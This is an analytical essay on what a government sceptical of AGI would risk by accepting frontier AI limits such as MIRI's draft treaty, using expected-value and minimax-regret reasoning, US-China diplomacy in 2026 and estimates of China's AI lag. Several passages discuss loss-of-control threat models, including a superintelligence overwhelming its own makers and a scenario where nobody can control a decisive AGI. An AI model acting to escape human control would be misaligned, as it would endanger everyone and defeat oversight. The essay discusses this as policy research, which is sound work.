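# What accepting limits on frontier AI could cost a state that doubts AGI, if its doubt is wrong

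## What a state that doubts AGI is being asked to accept

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems by training them on very large collections of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips. Frontier limits are agreed ceilings or bans on developing AI more capable than today's leading systems. States have not yet agreed to any, though researchers have drafted some and the heads of several leading AI companies have asked for a slowdown.

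Most people who argue for limits on frontier AI believe that very powerful AI is close. But a government could also accept the limits because it thinks such AI is far off, or expects it to matter less than its promoters claim. That government would see little to lose in promising not to build it, and might get something in return, such as calmer relations with a competitor. Here, "the doubter" means a state that signs for this reason, and "the rival" means the other main party, which expects the technology to matter greatly.

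### AGI, superintelligence and a decisive lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect AGI to come first, and they worry that AI able to do AI research could build its own successors and might reach superintelligence within months or a few years. Their proposed treaty would therefore stop development before anyone builds an AGI able to automate that research. So a state that signs a treaty against superintelligence would probably be giving up AGI too.

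AGI is decisive if it gives the state that has it a lasting military or economic superiority that others cannot offset. A two-year lead in factory productivity would be very valuable, but it would not be decisive if competitors then caught up.

People disagree about whether AGI could meet the condition. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026) quizzes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. By Sheehan's rough account, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks that once China had superintelligence, it could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States in permanent subservience. Sheehan doubts this and says people who work on nuclear security find it very hard to believe. Scher and colleagues, however, think a superintelligence that obeyed its owners might give them unrivalled economic, military or technological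 power.

Neither side can point to a test. Much of the military argument depends on whether AI could find and disable a nuclear arsenal before its owner caught up, and nuclear specialists' scepticism about that deserves weight. Their scepticism is less relevant to the economic half of the definition, because a state could keep all its warheads and still fall permanently behind in industry and science.

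A government that doubts AGI may think it is decades away, or may think it could arrive soon but be just one more useful technology. Either way, the government would expect to give up little by accepting limits on frontier AI.

### What one draft treaty would require

The most specific set of limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with anything like present methods could cause human extinction. Its technical governance team, Scher and colleagues, published the limits in a draft in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on an executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible.

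The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It counts chips in "H100-equivalents", a unit named after a widely used Nvidia processor.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | Ban |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
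| Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances general AI or would undermine verification | Ban, as narrow as possible |
| Use of existing AI, and narrow systems such as self-driving cars | Free to continue |

The ceiling is lower than the amount of computation used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues cite figures of about 4 × 10^24 operations for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both companies could keep running those models under the treaty, but neither could train another with as many operations.

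Simple arithmetic helps explain the 16-chip rule. Assume an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, which is a generous round number. A laboratory with sixteen of them, which cost half a million dollars in 2025, could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations unseen in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10^24. To enforce the rule, governments would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones, and inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the data centres.

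The ban on research is the part most likely to surprise a government that expected only a limit on large computers. MIRI proposes it because better algorithms can increase AI ability just as more chips can. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^25 operations today would fit under the 10^24 ceiling in a little over two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit some machine-learning research and check compliance through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills.

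The restrictions could last decades. The draft leaves the details open, but its suggested conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of success in alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build advanced AI with due caution. People who fear superintelligence chose those conditions, and none of them depends on whether a state that doubted AGI later decides it is valuable. Such a state also couldn't count on leaving without consequences, since coalition members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, in serious cases, with action to disrupt the offending project.

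A state that doubts AGI would still keep a good deal. Its companies could use existing models in factories, hospitals and offices, and keep building specialised systems. Scher and colleagues also point out that a government that doesn't share their fear of losing control of AI might still want a halt, because it would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and instability between great powers. They acknowledge drawbacks, including forgone benefits, losses to industry and the leak of sensitive information through inspections, and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

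### Who the doubter might be

China is the usual example of a state that doubts AGI. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, hosted a debate over whether Beijing was racing towards AGI and judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, at least on government policy. The debate was partly about what the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, meant in spring 2023 when it called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term can mean "artificial general intelligence" or simply "general-purpose AI". A later commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, seemed to use the second meaning, since it contrasted the term with specialised AI and did not mention machines smarter than people.

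The spending was modest as well. The industry ministry listed AGI as a funding area alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects aimed at data centres of 1,024 chips while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Beijing's main policy since then has been "AI+", which means adding AI to manufacturing, scientific research and almost everything else. In the interview with Thompson, Sheehan says Xi Jinping sees AI as something that enables a huge range of industries. Sheehan adds that AI is now by far the technology China's leaders care about most, so any doubt they have about AGI doesn't mean they are indifferent to AI.

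The evidence on the other side comes mainly from the laboratories. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI the company's destination, and the head of Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, called AGI the ultimate goal when the company committed about $52 billion over three years to computing infrastructure. Local governments in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have also announced AGI programmes, although ChinaTalk noted that their details focused on healthcare, city management and driving.

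Since that debate, the evidence has shifted somewhat toward the view that Chinese developers take AGI seriously. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 that shows Liang still committed to AGI, and a growing number of Chinese papers on AI that could govern its own improvement. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who admits to being an outlier, believes Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most observers think and see themselves as fast followers of the American laboratories. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks Chinese scientists often expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans expect it to come suddenly, through software. A government advised by such Chinese scientists might believe in AGI and still see little danger in accepting a limit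 on training runs.

Founders' statements are weak evidence of what a state believes, because they also help to attract staff and money. Spending would be better evidence, but American export controls keep the best chips out of China, so its small clusters could reflect either a shortage of chips or doubt about AGI. ChinaTalk's sceptic argued that a shortage did not explain them, because China added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024 and scattered them across small sites, which is an odd thing to do in a race. Bessent has since reported a "paucity of orders" from China even for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy under licence. That could reflect a lack of urgency or a determination to build chips at home. Several Chinese laboratories seem to be pursuing AGI in earnest, but the government that would sign a treaty has given no clear sign of expecting it soon.

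Washington has doubters too. Sheehan and nuclear specialists he has spoken to question whether AGI would be decisive, and ChinaTalk points to a split among Americans, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, over how soon it could arrive. A change of administration or advisers could put either camp in charge of a negotiation. Smaller states may be better examples of states that doubt AGI than the United States or China. MIRI expects those two countries to bring nearly everyone else into the treaty, and many of the other governments have no frontier laboratory and little reason to have formed a view on AGI.

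### Where the talks stand

In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, the United States and China agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first public test of support for limits came in September, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for both a global slowdown and continued restrictions on chip sales to China. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the slowdown.

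Beijing refused the proposal, which Chinese commentators treated as a way to protect an American lead. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). Chinese officials were still concerned about AI in general. That same weekend, China's minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks of AI, including one to the political regime itself (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). A day after his first remarks, Guo spoke of the need to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

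Trump also refused, on different grounds. He said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). A government that expects AI to settle the contest between great powers has a strong motive to refuse limits while it leads. A doubter faces the choice of accepting limits only if its rival expects AGI to matter and would rather halt than race, and neither government took that position in 2026.

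When Xi visited Washington later in September, the two presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The White House's name for the dialogue, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", can mislead. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, and that the Chinese text says only "AI". Before the next round, in November, Bessent outlined plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The arrangement included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

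Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to stay under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described the outcome as "minimum guardrails" but did not say what they were. The next day Bessent reported only one specific rule, that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule governs how armies use AI but does not limit how capable AI may become. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data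 centres abroad.

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not agreed to cap training, limit chip clusters or ban research. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If a proposal like MIRI's is ever formally negotiated, a government that doubts AGI will be tempted to treat giving up frontier AI as a minor concession. Its advisers will have to estimate what it would lose by signing if its doubt is wrong.

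## Comparing the choices if AGI proves decisive

A government that doubts AGI has roughly three choices when another state proposes limits on frontier AI. It can sign, it can refuse and keep deploying existing kinds of AI in factories, hospitals and offices, or it can refuse and race to build AGI itself.

The outcome of each choice depends on whether AGI will prove decisive and whether the limits would hold the rival back, and the government can't know either when it decides. Expected value and minimax regret, two of decision theory's best-known rules for choosing under such uncertainty, can lead to opposite decisions about frontier limits.

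### Expected value and minimax regret

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that wins $10 one time in four and loses $2 the other three times has an expected value of $1. The expected-value rule is to pick the choice with the highest expected value, an idea that *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) dates to the 1700s. The rule requires a probability for every outcome, and these are hard to estimate for a technology nobody has built.

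In 1951 the American statistician Leonard Savage put forward a rule that needs no probabilities. It starts from what a wrong choice costs. Savage (1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, defined the loss from a choice as the gap between what a person could have obtained by acting with certain knowledge of the circumstances and what the choice actually gives. Others called this gap "regret". Savage found the word "charged with emotion" and worried that it implied people always find out what they missed, but the name stuck. If w(c, s) is the payoff from choice c in circumstances s, then:

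regret of c in s = (best payoff that any available choice gives in s) − w(c, s)

To apply minimax regret, find each choice's largest regret across all the circumstances, then pick the choice for which that figure is smallest.

People often confuse this rule with maximin, which means picking the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Savage explained the difference with a ladder that might be defective. Replacing it loses one unit, while using it gains one unit if it is sound and loses ten if it breaks. Someone using maximin will throw the ladder away even after many safety tests have shown that it is probably sound, which Savage thought absurd. The regret rule also includes the loss from throwing away a good ladder, so test results can change the decision.

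### A worked example

The payoffs below are illustrative numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not estimates. Zero is the payoff if AGI is not decisive and the government has stayed with applications. The expected values assume a 5% chance that AGI is decisive and, if it is, an even chance that the limits fail.

| Choice | AGI not decisive | Decisive, limits hold | Decisive, limits fail | Largest regret | Expected value |
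|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | +2 | −10 | −70 | 40 | −0.1 |
| Refuse, stay with applications | 0 | −60 | −60 | 50 | −3 |
| Refuse, race | −5 | −30 | −30 | 20 | −6.25 |

Signing brings a small gain if AGI is not decisive, because the government gets calmer relations and gives up little. If AGI would have been decisive and the limits hold, neither side builds it, and the government loses 10 in forgone benefits. If the limits fail, through cheating or otherwise, the rival gets a decisive AGI while the government has shut down its own research.

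A government that stays with applications loses 60 whenever AGI is decisive, because the rival builds it unopposed. That is slightly better than signing a treaty that fails, because the government has kept its researchers at work. A government that races loses 5 if AGI is not decisive and 30 if it is. The 30 accounts for the chance of losing the race and for the race's danger and expense. A government that refuses the treaty has no limits to rely on, so its payoff is the same in both columns where AGI is decisive.

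To find the regrets, take one column at a time:

- If AGI is not decisive, the best payoff is +2, from signing. The regrets are 0 for signing, 2 for staying with applications and 7 for racing.
- If AGI is decisive and the limits hold, the best payoff is −10, again from signing. The regrets are 0, 50 and 20.
- If AGI is decisive and the limits fail, the best payoff is −30, from racing. The regrets are 40, 30 and 0.

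The largest regrets are therefore 40, 50 and 20, and a government that follows minimax regret should race.

The expected values point the other way. There is a 95% chance that AGI is not decisive and a 2.5% chance of each decisive outcome, which gives:

- Sign: 0.95 × 2 − 0.025 × 10 − 0.025 × 70 = −0.1
- Stay with applications: 0.95 × 0 − 0.05 × 60 = −3
- Race: −0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 30 = −6.25

Racing does badly here because the government will probably spend the money for nothing. That hardly matters under minimax regret, which ignores probabilities and compares a regret of only 7 from a needless race with a regret of 40 from a failed treaty.

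A government would not need to doubt AGI much for signing to have a higher expected value than racing. If the limits have an even chance of failing, signing is better as long as the probability that AGI is decisive is below 41%. That threshold depends heavily on how likely the limits are to fail. If they were certain to fail, it would drop to about 15%. If their chance of failing were below one in three, signing would be better even for a government that was sure AGI would be decisive.

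### What the doubter would otherwise have done

If the government signs and AGI turns out to be decisive, its average payoff is −40, given even odds on the limits. Its loss from signing is the difference between that payoff and what it would have had without the treaty, not the −40 itself or the gap between it and a state that built AGI first.

If the government would otherwise have stayed with applications, it would have ended up at −60, so signing left it 20 better off on average. If it would otherwise have raced, it would have ended up at −30, so signing left it 10 worse off on average. The government was equally wrong about AGI in both cases, but in the first the treaty reduced its loss.

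Signing protects a doubting state only if the limits hold. In that case, the state does 50 better than it would have done with applications, because the treaty stopped a rival that it would not have tried to keep up with. If the limits fail, it does 10 worse. On these figures, signing is better than staying with applications for any government, however likely it thinks a decisive AGI is, unless the limits have more than a five-in-six chance of failing.

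A state that doubts AGI and refuses limits will probably not race to build it, because racing is expensive and the government expects the benefits to be distant or small. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state has no motive to race for superintelligence if it doesn't see its strategic importance.

China's "AI+" policy fits this pattern. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the state planning commission will expand the programme during the 2026–2030 five-year plan, and the country already has more than 30 national bases for testing applications. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction Chinese developers have taken partly to constraints on the industry, so it may not be entirely a choice. The obvious guess is that Beijing would carry on as before if it turned down a treaty, though none of this is direct evidence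 of that.

If the government really would not race, its advisers should take racing off the list and work out the regrets again. With two choices left, the best payoff when the limits fail is −60. Signing now has a largest regret of 10, and staying with applications still has one of 50. Minimax regret and expected value both favour signing. (Maximin would still lead the government to refuse, since −70 is worse than −60, even though signing risks an extra loss of 10 for the chance of doing 50 better.)

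The guess about Beijing could become outdated, because Chinese developers already seem to take AGI more seriously than their government does. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He or she also reports that in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival after an "intelligence explosion". The *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Negotiations could also change the doubter's mind, because a rival that offers a lot to stop a technology gives others a reason to take that technology seriously.

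An adviser can allow for this by estimating the probability, r, that a government which refuses to sign would race. If AGI is decisive, refusing gives an average of −60 + 30r, and signing gives −40. The two are equal when r is two-thirds. If r is lower, signing leaves the government better off even though it was wrong about AGI. This comparison slightly overstates the value of refusing, because it assumes that the race starts at once. A government that spent five years on applications before racing would probably end up between −60 and −30.

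The right comparison also varies by country. In the United States, private companies are already building frontier AI, and they would presumably continue if a sceptical administration turned down a treaty. Refusal by the United States therefore looks much more like racing, whatever the president believes about AGI. A smaller state with no frontier laboratory would almost certainly keep to building applications if it refused. China is somewhere between these two cases.

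### If nobody could control it

The example so far assumes that whoever builds a decisive AGI will control it. Racing looks much worse without that assumption, and Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption is least likely to hold in exactly the circumstances that would make a state want to race.

They accept the two premises of the case for an American race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the state that built it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what is at stake. They then argue that these premises make the race self-defeating.

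An AI able to overwhelm the armed forces of the great powers could overwhelm those of its own makers, so losing control of it would threaten the winner's survival. The premises also make loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other states would have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in ability. In a sudden jump, existing methods of control might stop working, and researchers would have little time to develop new ones. A race would add to the risk by drawing people and money away from research on control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall, but they claim that anyone who believes in the decisive advantage should think loss of control more likely than they otherwise would.

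They add two other dangers. A nuclear power that saw that its deterrent would soon be useless might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. If the project succeeded, the few people who controlled the system might have enough power to overturn their own country's constitution.

A state that doubts AGI is unlikely to threaten the kind of attack that might slow a rival's race to build it. Katzke and Futerman say that a state could race without much risk of war if its adversaries had not "woken up" to superintelligence, but that it would then have no reason to race, since nobody would be racing against it. The second claim holds only for a state with purely defensive motives. A rival that wanted superiority for its own sake could race while the doubter took no notice. This is one reason to assign such a low payoff to staying with applications when AGI is decisive.

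Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if the other also holds back. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by doing what it expects the other to do. On those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. This is why they think even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough.

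They also show how a state could rationally decide to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than a loss of control, it will build. But a treaty that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision.

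The same reasoning can be added to the table as a case in which AGI is powerful and nobody can control it. Suppose everyone loses 100 if anyone builds it, and a signatory gets +2 if the limits hold and nobody does. When the limits hold, the regrets are 0 for signing and 102 for each kind of refusal. When they fail, every choice yields −100, so every regret is 0. The largest regrets across the table are now 40 for signing and 102 for the other two, so the minimax regret choice changes from racing to signing.

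A government that adds a decisive AGI to the table in case its doubt is wrong has little reason to leave out an uncontrollable one. It may object to adding a disaster it doesn't believe in, and the objection has some merit, because under minimax regret one extreme case can decide the choice however improbable it is.

Other theorists doubt that a shared danger would restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which the winner takes everything and both sides suffer any catastrophe. In simplified form, a state that deploys first gets the value of victory minus the expected harm from catastrophe, while a state that waits as its rival deploys gets the value of defeat minus the same harm. The harm cancels out, so the state compares only victory and defeat. Tan calls the conditions in which rational states deploy against their common interest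 the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the harm from catastrophe increases. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing are already in this region.

The harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the comparison only if the rival would deploy anyway. If waiting means that nobody deploys, then waiting avoids the catastrophe, and that harm counts again. Tan's result is therefore a strong reason to worry about whether limits would hold, but a much weaker reason to think they would be useless if they did.

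In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result with a different model. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI. The risk of a disaster that would ruin both rises as the leader's technology gets further ahead of safety work. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is moderate, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint, and if it is high, racing is unstable. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide what they have built.

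Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But in their model, profits grow smoothly with ability, with no single prize for finishing first. A decisive AGI would be closer to the prize in Tan's model, so a state that wrongly doubted AGI could not count on fear of disaster to restrain its rival.

### Objections to minimax regret

The most common complaint about minimax regret is that it ignores probabilities. Savage's example is an even-money bet, offered in 1954, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. The regret from being wrong is the same on either side, so the rule amounts to tossing a coin. Savage expected any sensible reader to bet against obsolescence without hesitation. A government that thinks decisive AGI is about as unlikely will not see one column in a table as a reason to race.

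Savage defended the rule only as a rule of thumb. He thought it reasonable when the largest regret it allowed was quite small compared with what other serious options risked. A person following it could then tell a friend who confidently recommended another option that the most they could lose was trivial. Racing fails that test in the worked example. Its largest regret is 20, which is lower than the 40 for signing but not trivial.

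Manski offers a stronger defence, which is that decision-makers sometimes have no credible probabilities to use. Statisticians who rely on probabilities have long disagreed about where the starting figures should come from. This argument applies with some force to AGI because the government's low estimate is the judgement that may be mistaken. Multiplying the worst outcomes by 5% therefore means assuming from the start that the government is nearly right.

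A government that can't give an exact probability may still be able to give a range, though. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes a compromise for people in this position. They find the highest average regret each choice could have within the range, then pick the choice for which it is lowest. Suppose the government puts the chance of a decisive AGI between 1% and 20%, and the chance that the limits would then fail between 25% and 75%. Signing has an average regret of at most 0.20 × 0.75 × 40, or 6, compared with 8.6 for racing and 10.6 for staying with applications. The government would therefore sign, without having to settle on a single probability such as 5%.

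Governments also decide in groups, and Savage considered a version of the rule for people who share aims but disagree about the facts. The group picks the option that minimises the largest loss any member expects. Savage called this "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or nearly all do. One adviser certain that AGI was coming and that the limits would fail would have as much influence as a roomful of sceptics. Anyone who understood the rule could also exaggerate their views to change the result.

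The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the other standard objection in 1954. Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody picks can change which of the other options is chosen. Suppose the government in the worked example could also sign and secretly build AGI. This is worth 0 if AGI is not decisive. If AGI is decisive, it is worth +15 when the limits hold the rival back, and −90 when the limits collapse and the rival uses its lead against a government it knows has cheated. The secret project's largest regret is 60, so the government rejects it. But the project would have been the best choice when the limits held, so adding it raises the largest regret of racing from 20 to 45. Signing stays at 40 and replaces racing as the government's choice.

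Savage admitted that this would be absurd if the rule were meant to find the best choice, but replied that it was not. He added that the effect is less strange in a group. A banquet committee about to order chicken might well compromise on duck after learning that goose was available. The economist Amartya Sen argued that formal consistency cannot settle the matter without the context of the decision. Manski answers that the inconsistency matters only if it makes people worse off, and that it need never lead them to choose an option that another beats in every respect.

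*Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that adding a dominated option, one that some other option always matches or beats, cannot change a ranking based on minimax regret. More generally, under minimax regret an added option can change the decision only if it would be the best choice in some circumstances. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts this condition instead of requiring that preferences never depend on which other options are available. Without that stricter requirement, preferences may no longer form a single consistent order, as *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) acknowledges.

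For a government considering frontier limits, the menu problem is mostly a reason to be strict about which options it compares. An official who wanted to discourage signing could insist on including a race that the government would never start, which would raise the largest regret of signing from 10 to 40. Leaving out a realistic option can distort the result just as badly. Manski notes that minimax regret often favours dividing resources between two options where possible, as when a health service gives some patients one treatment and the rest another. In the worked example, the ideal split between signing and racing would be one-third signing and two-thirds racing. A government can't partly sign a treaty, but it could sign and keep some ability to catch up.

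## Whether the limits would keep the state permanently behind

A state that is behind in AI when it signs may stay behind for as long as the limits last. How likely that is depends on how the limits are designed. Negotiators could freeze every country's AI at its present level. They could set one ceiling for everyone, as Scher and colleagues propose. Or they could give each country a fixed share, as the leading naval powers did with battleships in 1922. The state's advisers need to know how far behind it is before they can judge how each design would affect it.

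### How far China trails

Lag is the time by which one state's best AI trails the other's. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts China about seven months behind the United States, and Scher and colleagues guess about six. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that puts the lag at only four months for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months, because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). Seven months is a reasonable middle figure, but nobody knows the lag to within a month or two.

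Chinese state media prefer to give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, cites a figure of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. Both figures are compatible with a seven-month lag, since a few points on a test can take months to gain.

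A treaty could also change the lag. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. They consider what would happen if American companies slowed down without a Chinese deal, but the distinction matters for a treaty too. If much of China's progress comes from following American models, China might need much longer than seven months to make the same progress alone.

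### What seven months is worth

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, were doubling about every 3.6 months. A simple formula turns a lag into a gap in task length:

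ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, models seven months behind have a time horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(7/3.6), or about 3.85. The best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, so models seven months behind would have one of about seven hours.

The table shows the ratio for several lags. The last column assumes a faster doubling time, chosen for illustration. Scher and colleagues think the next country is roughly two years behind the United States and China, which corresponds to the two-year row.

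| Lag | Ratio if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Ratio if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 4 |
| 7 months | 3.85 | 11 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 23 |
| 2 years | about 100 | about 4,100 |

A government that expects AI to remain an ordinary technology could easily miss the effect in the last column. If AI began to speed up AI research, a state could stay seven months behind and still see the gap in ability grow. Limits that stopped both sides before that point would keep the gap from growing.

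The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change either way would put the ratio for seven months between about 3.4 and 4.5. The horizons are much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the normal variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

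But the ratio between two models' task lengths doesn't measure relative national power, and it isn't a very good measure of the difference between the models either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between two and thirty minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A nearly fourfold gap in task length could reflect a small or large difference in ability, depending on where it falls.

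METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times those in Google's. If the projections exaggerate task lengths for American and Chinese models by the same factor, the ratio between the two countries' task lengths doesn't change. But Naam also found that task length in OpenAI's real work was growing much more slowly than projected, which would make each month of lag less important. If task length doubled only once a year, a seven-month lag would mean a 1.5-fold difference in task length.

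Models are weaker still where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). National power depends heavily on judgement in hard-to-check tasks, and on whether factories, ministries and armies can use the models. A country with seven-hour models in every factory might well be stronger than one with 27-hour models in a few software companies. But the same ratio could matter a great deal if it meant that only one country's models could do AI research unaided.

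### The larger gap in chips

A country's power also depends on how many copies of a model it can run, which depends on its chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They used the size and number of cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the site's buildings could supply to chips. From that and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that Horinger had computing capacity equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

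The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much as Horinger, or about eight times as much if Horinger is at the top of its range. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so China probably has no rival to Colossus 2.

The national totals are somewhat closer. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The lag formula can be reversed to convert this ratio into months, by multiplying the doubling time by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. World capacity doubles about every seven months, Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so a sevenfold gap is about 20 months of growth. China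 may therefore be seven months behind in models and nearly two years behind in chips, so it matters a great deal which of the two a treaty limits.

### What a freeze would do

Under a freeze, each country keeps the best AI it has and builds nothing better. If the United States had 27-hour models and China had seven-hour models, the ratio of 3.85 between them would last as long as the treaty. China's lag in time would grow by a month every month, because China would still not have reached a level the United States had already reached.

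A freeze on AI capabilities alone would let both countries keep adding chips, so the United States could still use its larger supply to run more copies of its AI systems. If the freeze also covered chips, China would stay at about a seventh of the American total.

### What an equal ceiling would do

An equal ceiling lets the trailing state keep building until it reaches the limit. If the ceiling were set at today's best American models, China would reach it in about seven months at the current pace, and the lag would be gone. If it were set at a time horizon of 100 hours, the United States would reach it in about seven months and China in about fourteen, and the two would then be level.

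Scher and colleagues would cap the number of operations used in training, because inspectors can't easily measure a model's ability. Their ceiling of 10^24 operations is so low that a lead in chips would hardly matter for training any one model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site as 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second. At half that speed, the site could perform 10^24 operations in about three and a half hours. Colossus 2 would need about 15 minutes, but the cap would prevent its operator from using the saved hours to train a bigger model.

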